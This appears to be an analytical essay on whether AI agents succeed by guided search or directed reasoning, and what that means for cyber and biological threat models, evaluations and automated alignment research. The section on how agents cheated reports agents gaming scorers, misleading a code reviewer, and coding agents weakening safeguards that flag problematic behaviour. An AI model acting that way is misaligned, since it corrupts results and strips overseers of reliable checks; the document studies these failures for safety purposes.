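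*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, introduces a tool for this called the Jacobian lens. The lens uses J, the average effect that a small change in one layer's activations has on the final layer, measured over a thousand samples of text. It multiplies the layer's activations, h, by J and then by W, the matrix that turns the final layer into scores for words. Apart from a rescaling step, the result, W × J × h, gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations make the model more likely to write, now or later.

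Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detects it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the strength of the "spider" pattern with that of "ant", the answer changed to 6. Anthropic had published similar examples of two-step recall in 2025, using an earlier method.

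Across 50 questions of this type, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so the network seems to have identified the animal before it computed the number of legs. If the animal swap had worked only because the "ant" pattern contained some of the pattern for "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

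The lens reads only a small part of the activations, called the J-space in the paper, so it could have missed the important part. To check, the researchers used a separate method to find the pattern for each unspoken step, then divided it into the parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part accounted for only about 10–15% of the pattern's variation. The researchers then repeated the swaps on 90 questions.

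| What the researchers swapped | Predicted answer |
| --- | --- |
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside the J-space | 28% |
| The part outside, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

For questions like these, the lens therefore finds most of what determines the answer. It was less reliable in another test, which swapped one country, month, animal or number word for another across sixteen kinds of question. Only 76 of 192 swaps worked, and swaps of number words did poorly. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or the lens may pick out the wrong patterns.

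Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, reports that Claude's performance on multi-step reasoning fell to almost zero when the team deleted the active contents of the J-space throughout a text. Claude still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in passages about as well as before.

This suggests a possible test for recall. If a model can still produce a proof after the deletion, it is probably reciting a well-memorised one. If it can't, the result is ambiguous, because the deletion also makes the model worse at tasks such as summarising and writing rhymes, and a long proof might fail for many reasons.

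### Planning and search inside the network

Rhymes provide evidence of planning. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens showed "fight" before Claude had written any of the second line. When the researchers replaced the planned "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme.

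Planning a rhyme doesn't show that the model searched, since it may have produced only one candidate. Studies of game-playing networks give stronger evidence of looking ahead. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the neural network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero without the search program it normally runs with, so the network chose each move in a single pass. In some positions, the network represented the best move two turns ahead, and interfering with that representation made its choice of the current move worse. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues found that a network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, forms plans for the boxes before moving them, and that editing those plans changes what it does.

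In both cases, the network could compare possible futures between a fixed input and a single output, without showing the comparison. The Sokoban network is recurrent, so it processes the same position several times before each move, as Huginn does with text. This gives it more room for silent search than an ordinary language model has in one pass. Both games also have fixed rules and small boards, and the networks were trained on huge numbers of positions. A network that looks two moves ahead in chess may not have learned a search method that it could use on an open problem in geometry.

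The Anthropic paper gives a rough idea of how much a language model can do in a single pass. When asked for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49. In the lens, 21 became the top word at around layer 71, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers. The model took three steps in sequence and had little depth left for a fourth. When Claude silently counted the characters in a line of 40, the lens showed "forty" alongside 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". Claude may have been comparing several candidates, or it may just have been uncertain about one estimate.

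Anthropic estimates that the J-space holds a few dozen concepts at a time. If candidate ideas have to pass through it, a model can't consider thousands of them at a single token. But over a trace of several million tokens, even a few candidates that the model doesn't write down, at a small fraction of the tokens, would add up to a large search. The model may also rule out some candidates outside the J-space, where more than nine-tenths of the network's activity lies.

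### How far the tools have come

Anthropic's interpretability team originally aimed to explain its models' mechanisms completely. Lindsey writes that the team now prioritizes work that could help with safety within about 18 months. A full account has proved difficult, while translating activations into readable text has gone better. Anthropic already uses these translations to monitor its models but does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from complete explanations a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

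One of the translation tools produces sentences instead of lists of words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first copy describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the more information the description must contain.

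The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so a description could include a plausible detail that the activation does not contain, as long as the second copy can still rebuild the activation. The researchers therefore confirmed their findings with other methods, and an evaluator who used such a description to explain a discovery would have to do the same.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have also improved the Jacobian lens. They divide the activations into clusters, fit a separate lens to each, and mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, the new version finds intermediate steps more reliably, but they describe the work as preliminary.

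All the experiments on language models described here used questions whose intermediate steps the researchers already knew, so they could easily choose what to swap. The central idea of a new proof is harder to look for. The lens works best on single-token concepts, and "class field tower" is longer than one token, although the Anthropic paper describes extensions for longer phrases.

A company could still try the method on one of its own discoveries. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI could check whether the idea of number fields of growing degree is already active in the model just before it first appears in the raw trace. It could then let the model continue from that point 100 times with the idea suppressed and 100 times with an unrelated idea suppressed.

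If the model soon returned to number fields by another route, its understanding of the problem was probably leading it there. If it pursued other ideas and seldom reached the proof, the discovery depended more on that idea coming up when it did. OpenAI should also examine the model's activations during the abandoned attempts. If dozens of other approaches were briefly active but never appeared in the text, counting only those in the trace would understate how much the model searched.

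## What the difference changes in threat models

A threat model describes who might use an AI system to cause harm, how they would do it and what obstacles they would face. If the agent depends on guided search, the main obstacle is often checking whether each attempt worked. Someone looking for a flaw in a program can run a copy on their own computer, see the result of an attempt within seconds and try again, but someone trying to cause biological harm needs a laboratory, and each test can take days or weeks.

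The invented example below shows how much the checker's speed matters to someone who wants a 95% chance of at least one success.

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts needed | One-minute tests, 100 at a time | One-week tests, ten at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | half an hour | nearly six years |
| 1 in 10 | about 30 | one minute | three weeks |

Directed reasoning makes the most difference where tests are slow. A proposer that is a hundred times better saves half an hour with the fast test and almost six years with the slow one. Guided search should therefore lead to software attacks well before it leads to harms that need laboratory testing.

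Software attacks have come first. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Some of these companies sell security products, so test results are better evidence than their letter. According to *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, Anthropic found that on one public benchmark, GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, turns software flaws into complete working attacks about as often as Claude Mythos Preview does.

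This order doesn't show that the agents were searching, because easily checked answers also help developers train models to reason. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily verify answers and developers can use reinforcement learning. How easily results can be checked is therefore a reasonable guide to which risks come first, whether agents search or reason.

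### Biology and the cost of a laboratory test

Biological risk evaluations often use written questions instead of laboratory experiments. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and other groups published in 2025, contains questions about problems that come up in laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 answered about 44% of them correctly, while expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. This is good evidence that the model had useful knowledge, but it doesn't show whether a person could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

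Active Site, a research organisation, tested this directly in a randomised trial in 2025 with 153 novices. About 5% of those with access to language models completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. That is four or five people in each group, far too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Both studies used models that are now old, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. But they suggest that a high score on written questions may not carry over to the laboratory.

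Neither study separates directed reasoning from recall. For a known threat, recall may be the larger concern, because an agent can repeat published information without discovering anything. Evaluators could test directed reasoning by giving an agent a harmless laboratory problem with an unpublished answer and allowing it only five experiments, so that an agent that needed hundreds of trials would fail.

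### Cryptography

The work needed to check a result can also vary widely within one field. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other targets a version of AES, a widely used cipher, that has fewer rounds of scrambling than the full one. Neither attack affected systems in use.

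Cryptography Engineering (2026) explains that the HAWK attack is much easier to verify because it runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES attack is a subtle speedup. A formal proof can help confirm it, but an expert may still have to check that the theorem states the right claim. If ease of checking were all that mattered, the HAWK attack should have come well before the AES one. Anthropic announced them together, which is weak evidence against a strict ordering.

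On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards and, according to the companies, pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies reported them to the government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact timelines.

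Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the models searched or reasoned, and the answer affects who could repeat the discovery. If the models tried a huge number of candidate attacks, a group with a weaker model and a lot of computing power might succeed too. If the discovery depended on an unusual idea, other groups might have to wait for a comparable model. The announcement may also help other groups because they now know there is something to find, a little like Gowers's hint to look for a counterexample.

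Replacing the vulnerable cryptography makes sense in either case. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

### What a small test misses

Suppose a model has a 0.001 chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt. An evaluator who makes 100 attempts has only a 9.5% chance of seeing a success, and could easily conclude that the model can't do the task. Someone who makes 10,000 attempts will almost surely get a success.

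More testing soon becomes impractical. A hundred failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that an attacker with 10,000 attempts has less than a 10% chance of success, an evaluator would need about 284,000 attempts without a success, or 28 times as many as the attacker makes. At $10 per attempt, the test would cost $2.8 million.

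Cyber tests with small token budgets can underestimate what models can do. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study by the UK's AISI with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. Twenty-five short runs use as many tokens as one long run. They would solve about 72% of the tasks if the model had a 5% chance on every task in each run, but only 5% if it solved the same tasks every time. The evaluator has to try both the long run and the short runs to find out which case is closer to the truth.

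AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated how long a cyber task can be, measured by the time a skilled human would need, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For the best models, this was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two such simulations and found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off.

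### Longer runs or more attempts

A rising curve could come from more search or from longer reasoning. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) helped to separate the two by comparing one long run with ten shorter runs on the same total budget. The table gives the average success rate of six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

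| Test | One long run | At least one success in ten shorter runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 63% | 65% |

Separate attempts helped a great deal on the academic questions but much less on the longer tasks, and newer models tended to gain less from them. The example with a 0.001 chance per attempt therefore probably fits short tasks and older models best. On long tasks, evaluators may miss more by stopping each run early than by making too few attempts.

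But a long run can also contain plenty of search. The models could submit up to 999 answers in each run, and in some runs they learned whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and by 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. Feedback probably made less difference on SWE-Bench Pro because the models could already run code on the software tasks, whereas they had no tools for the academic questions. Someone who gives a model a way to check answers it couldn't check before can therefore make it much more capable without changing the model itself.

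AISI suggests that extra computing power helps little where feedback is weak, and gives HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, as an example. All six models stopped getting better at it within the usual token budget. However, telling the models their scores had no significant effect on their success, so weak feedback may not be why they stopped improving. The models may have lacked the necessary knowledge, or the grading may have been too coarse. HealthBench doesn't test dangerous biology, so it provides little evidence about biological risk.

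### METR's time horizons

The evaluation organisation METR uses a similar measure across a wider set of tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and now reaches up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The 27-hour figure can't be compared directly with AISI's 14 hours, which is for an 80% success rate on different tasks.

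The growth rate of time horizons seems more certain than their exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times, about as large as the variation between people, could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

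Like a success rate, a time horizon doesn't show whether the agent searched or reasoned. Tasks without an automatic checker would be more informative. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff judged none of the new AI evaluations that models designed to be useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This suggests that directed reasoning is still weaker where feedback is scarce, although two kinds of task are limited evidence.

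Real work may also be harder than the test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a good reason not to apply a benchmark horizon directly to a messy real attack, but a weaker reason to dismiss a risk where attackers can choose the task, since they can look for the targets that most resemble a benchmark.

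### Who could act, and what might stop them

The two ways of finding an attack call for different defences.

| | Guided search | Directed reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can act | Anyone with a checker and money for many attempts, even with an older model | Anyone with access to a strong enough model |
| Main cost | Attempts and checks | Access to the model and long reasoning |
| What others might notice | Many similar requests, or many failed attempts on a target | A few requests that may look ordinary |
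| Limits on computing power | Reduce the number of attempts | Help less once the model exists |
| Limits on checkers | Can stop the search | Help less, because a few tests may be enough |

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) considers the effects of improving AI systems by using more computing power while they run (inference compute). Stealing a model becomes less valuable to someone who wants to run it on a large scale, because they still have to pay for all that computing. But someone who needs only a few very good answers, for instance about biological weapons, can spend heavily on those. This makes more models dangerous in the wrong hands.

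Ord's argument also weakens the case for rules based on training compute. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold at 10²⁵ operations. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times as much inference compute, so the EU's threshold would not cover it. Inference can also be spread across many smaller data centres, which governments would find harder to monitor. Ord still thinks training thresholds are useful, because the most capable systems will probably need a lot of training too, and because extra inference eventually stops helping.

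His analysis doesn't separate search from reasoning, since inference compute can run either 10,000 short attempts or one very long one. Thousands of similar requests to a commercial model might stand out to an outsider trying to spot misuse, but a single long run might not. The developer would see neither if the attacker had downloaded the model.

Current prices suggest that limits on computing power would do little against ordinary cyberattacks. According to *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, AISI priced a 100-million-token run on its simulated networks at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an estimated $46 with the downloadable GLM-5.2. An earlier outside estimate of $12,500 per attempt isn't comparable, because it was for a different model and priced every token at the higher output rate. Limits on computing power make more sense against efforts the size of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes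 run, which used about 10,000 agents.

Restricting checkers works only if someone controls them. Nobody can stop a person from testing attacks on their own copy of a program, but the owner of a live system can block repeated attempts and watch for failures, and laboratory suppliers can screen their customers. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so the agent faced no penalty for failed attempts. On a defended network, failures could reveal the attacker, which should hinder an agent that relies on trial and error more than one that needs few attempts. AISI could measure this by ending each run after a fixed number of detectable mistakes.

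### Reasons to give the distinction less weight

An attack that shuts down a hospital's computers does the same harm whether the agent found it by search or by reasoning across fields. This is a good reason to fix known flaws without waiting to find out how an agent discovered them. The mechanism still matters for preparation, because it helps predict which attacks will come next and who will be able to repeat them.

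A limit that worked last year may also stop mattering as token prices fall, since a tenfold drop cuts the cost of a $30,000 search to $3,000. But cheaper tokens don't shorten a week-long experiment. With 1-in-1,000 odds and ten tests at a time, the laboratory search still takes nearly six years even if the model is free. Lower token prices therefore widen the gap between software and laboratory risks, unless laboratory tests also become cheaper and faster.

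The most serious objection is that developers can turn search into something that looks like reasoning. Ord describes how DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The network chose moves with the help of search, a new version learned to predict those choices, and the cycle repeated. The final version had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, which is still a professional level.

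If the same process works for language models, an attack that takes 10,000 attempts today may take the next model only a few. In October 2025, Ord noted that companies had not yet made it work for language models. Even if they do, someone has to pick out the good results before training on them, so the process should advance fastest where results are already easy to check. It is much less certain that the skills it produces would carry over to laboratory biology. A threat model that relies on an attack needing a long search should therefore have an expiry date, and evaluators should repeat the test with each new model.

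### Safety frameworks

AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out which capabilities would require stronger precautions. The 2025 frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind defined capability levels by what a model could do or help people do. None had separate levels for search and reasoning. OpenAI's came closest in biology, where it distinguished helping novices create known threats from helping experts create new ones, but a model could discover a new threat by either search or reasoning.

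In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, and it initially limited the most powerful of these capabilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Under the 2025 framework, a model could reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. It could qualify whether it succeeded on its first attempt or its ten-thousandth.

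Basing precautions on what a model can do makes sense, because both models could cause the same damage. But the threshold then depends partly on the test's budget. Ord points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to account for inference compute. Developers could also report how many attempts each success took, how long each run was and what it cost to check a result. A government could use these figures to estimate who else could afford the same attack, and how soon.

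## What the difference changes for automating alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, even when the systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. AI companies want agents to take over much of this work because human researchers are scarce and slow. An agent that depends on guided search can help wherever a checker can tell good work from bad. Some of the field's most important questions have no such checker, so anyone who gives an agent those questions has to rely on its reasoning.

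### Which alignment work has a checker

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it, not by the kind of thinking behind it. In "number go up" work, a single measurement determines how good a result is. In normal science, experiments or formal proofs settle most disputes, although interpreting them takes judgement. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't class it as conceptual research because people could test it with mathematics and experiments.

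Most alignment tasks have a part that someone can check and a part that nobody can.

| Task | What a checker can establish | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise a model's score on a deception benchmark | Whether the score rose | Whether the model deceives less elsewhere |
| Train a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations, to detect lies | Its error rate on labelled examples | Whether it detects kinds of lie missing from the examples |
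| Reproduce a published result | Whether the same numbers come out | Whether the original interpretation was right |
| Show that a method will work on stronger models | How it does on models that exist | Whether the trend continues |
| Judge an argument that a system is safe to release | Whether its facts and calculations are correct | Whether it overlooks a way to fail |

Even in mathematics, most failures can come from the part of the work that has no checker. In Google DeepMind's audit of Erdős problems, most of the technically correct proofs answered the wrong question. A safety argument can fail in the same way if every step is correct but the conclusion is wrong for the system in question.

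### Leike, Wentworth and Carlsmith

Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) argues that evaluating work is easier than producing it, including in alignment research. Guided search depends on this difference. FunSearch needed about a million samples to find its cap set, but a short program could check each one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike limited the claim to "a lot of tasks".

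The best objection is that the gap may be small when there is nothing to test an answer against. *Training AI to do alignment research* illustrates this worry, before replying to it, with a dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano about how fast AI would take off. In 2021, many people who followed the dispute couldn't tell who was right. Carlsmith adds that researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is good. They also judge a colleague's work partly by knowing that the colleague is trying to get it right, and they may not know this about an AI. Leike's claim seems right for the first three rows of the table and unproven for the last two.

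John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, is more pessimistic. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. Wentworth argues that people who outsource thinking they couldn't do themselves often can't say what they need or recognise when they haven't got it. An expert can then satisfy them with work that only looks right.

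But people hire doctors and engineers all the time without sharing their skills. Carlsmith also points out that human researchers working alone would still have to recognise a solution, so if nobody can recognise good alignment research, leaving it to people won't work either. This is a strong reply to the claim that outsourcing can't work, but a weaker objection remains. People get better at recognising a solution by working on the problem, so a company that stops doing its own alignment research will become a worse judge of what its agents produce.

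Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental research first, then using it to find out how far people can trust AI on conceptual questions. For example, researchers could train an agent on problems of difficulty 1 and see whether it also does well at difficulty 2, where they can still check the answers. The result would be evidence of how well the agent does at difficulty 3, where they can't check them.

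*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that such a plan could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. Many of the tasks are vague and hard to supervise, and human judgement of them is flawed. Carlsmith partly agrees. He accepts that a company can repeat a failed training run but may not get a second chance after acting on a flawed safety argument, and that the case for trusting the first automated researchers is partly conceptual. He is cautiously optimistic, though, that people can manage the conceptual part themselves.

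How the agent succeeded at difficulty 2 matters a great deal for this plan. If it tried a thousand answers and kept the one with the best score, its success is very little evidence that it can do difficulty 3, where it will have no scores. If it worked out why one answer should be right and needed only a few tries, the same ability might also work at difficulty 3.

### More search with a faulty checker

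Suppose 0.1% of an agent's safety arguments are sound, and the checker passes all of these and 1% of the unsound ones. Only about 9% of the arguments that pass are sound, as with the weaker proposer's answers.

Generating more arguments doesn't change that percentage, but it makes a company more likely to find something to act on. The table assumes that the company accepts the first argument that passes.

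| Arguments generated | Nothing passes | Company accepts a sound argument | Company accepts an unsound argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 33% | 6% | 61% |
| 1,000 | Almost never | 9% | 91% |

After searching through ten arguments, the company would probably know that it had found none it could accept, whereas after 1,000 it would almost certainly have accepted one that was probably wrong. The extra search is worthwhile only if accepting a sound argument does at least ten times as much good as accepting an unsound one does harm. That is unlikely when the company is deciding whether to release a dangerous system.

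A better proposer or a second checker would help. A second checker with the same error rate would raise the 9% to 91%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first checker's. If it also passed half of the unsound arguments that the first checker passed, the figure would be 17%. Two AI reviewers trained on similar data could easily overlap that much in their mistakes.

Guided search can also make the checker less reliable, because the search can drift towards flaws the checker misses. If the checker began to pass 20% of unsound arguments, only about one in 200 of the arguments it passed would be sound. Smith could detect this kind of over-optimisation in his DNA experiment because he had a second score from separate data, but a safety argument has no second score.

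### Learning from a weak teacher

Anthropic has tested automated alignment research on problems where results can be scored. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes agents working on a small version of the problem of supervising an AI smarter than its supervisor. In this version, a weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels.

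The agents tried to raise the "performance gap recovered", which is the method's gain over the weak teacher divided by the gain the strong model would make if it trained on correct labels. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% recovers 15 of the 20 points and scores 0.75.

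Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods for predicting which of two chat replies people prefer, and scored 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. The agents could invent new methods and submit as many answers for scoring as they liked, so the researchers' score wasn't a matched-budget baseline.

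The methods only partly carried over. Wen and colleagues tested two of them on mathematics and programming, changing only their settings. The best one worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They tried only one way of getting the model's initial preferences, so this is weak evidence that the method can't work at that scale.

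The agents showed some signs of directed reasoning. In development runs, they did better without a fixed workflow, because they could test a hypothesis with little compute before starting a full training run. If a method failed because training had become unstable, an agent could find the cause in the logs and fix it, whereas a search guided only by the score might have dropped the idea. Wen and colleagues did not confirm these observations at full scale. People gave each agent a different broad research direction. Without these directions, the agents converged on a few approaches and scored lower.

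### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 a wider set of problems covering ten failures, including deception, following malicious instructions hidden in data, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing ways to train a small open model. Each proposal got about 30 minutes on one GPU.

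Each problem had three to five benchmarks. A method's score was the geometric mean of the share of possible improvement it achieved on each. A method that achieved 90% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero, whereas an ordinary average would be 60%. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and on almost all tests with Petri, an automated audit that holds conversations with the model. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.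 Several different checkers thus seem much harder to exploit than one.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 that had been scored. The highest of so many scores is also likely to be inflated by luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high.

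The agents' methods look more like guided search over known techniques than reasoning across fields. For sycophancy, 98% of proposals followed the approach of one 2023 paper, and for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Removing the initial literature review lowered the sycophancy score from 29.4% to 20.7%, though each condition had only one run. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that another model rated as novel, the winning method did much better on the Petri audit for power seeking and worse for sycophancy.

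In an early test on a larger system, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best data closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri audits had also guided the search, so the 65% may partly reflect fitting to Petri. Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of their improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

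### How the agents cheated

In the April experiment, the agents found ways to raise their scores that none of the researchers had predicted. An agent extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing its answer to only one test question and resubmitting. If the score rose, the new answer was right. Others trained with many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and built the next model on it. On the programming task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, so they no longer needed the weak teacher.

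Some shortcuts passed tests that researchers often use to catch them. In mathematics, for instance, agents found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. High-scoring methods that used patterns like this also did well on test questions from a different source. So an evaluator can't assume a method is sound just because it works on harder questions of the same type.

The August experiment blocked several of these routes. Agents submitted trained models instead of answers, and another copy of Claude read their code before it ran. A monitor later confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, agents imitated the benchmarks in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the 39 cases became a reported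 result.

The 2.4% is a minimum because it counts only the cheating that another Claude model detected. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Agents can also interfere with the checker. OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

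### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers the work the company's researchers give to agents. EconoTimes reports the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, which alone could produce a large rise in the success rate. Suppose agents always complete 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones. If the routine share of delegated work grew from 26% to 72%, the overall success rate would go from 23% to 46% even if the agents hadn't improved. To separate the two effects, OpenAI could give the March and October agents the same set of tasks.

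The success rate also depended on the type of work. From August to mid-October, it was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Ease of checking does not explain this gap well, since engineers can check that code by running and timing it.

None of these figures measures how well agents handle questions without a checker. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement. The researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to The Rundown AI, the success charts in OpenAI's previous report, from September, left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Those probably include many of the hardest tasks to judge. If 40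 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 40 are uncertain, leaving out the uncertain ones raises the success rate from 40% to 67%.

### What to require before trusting an agent

*Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that early successes could make people complacent about handing over research to AI. An evaluator can guard against this by asking for evidence of how the agent reaches its conclusions on questions with known answers.

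Held-out transfer is the easiest kind of evidence to collect. The final test should use new subjects and new models, and the agent should get only one submission, because repeated scoring would let it search for whatever scores well on the test. Success on all ten of the August failures is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. People also already knew how to measure these failures. The reuse test with hidden notes could show whether an agent carries over an idea or just restarts its search on each new problem.

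The agent should also register predictions. In the August experiment, each agent had to describe its method and motivation before training, and could not edit the description after seeing the result. This prevents an agent from inventing a rationale afterwards, but the descriptions contained no predicted results. An evaluator could also require the agent to predict its score and name a case where the method should fail. If an agent had understood the April method that relied on the strong model's guesses, it should have predicted that the method would fail on programming.

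Correct predictions can make up for a weak checker. Suppose an argument that passes the checker has a 9% chance of being sound, and a sound argument is four times as likely as an unsound one to lead to a correct, surprising prediction. Three independent correct predictions would raise the chance to about 86%. Predictions about how a method will behave on the next model are especially useful. Nobody can check them yet, but the agent can commit to an answer now and the company can score it after training the model.

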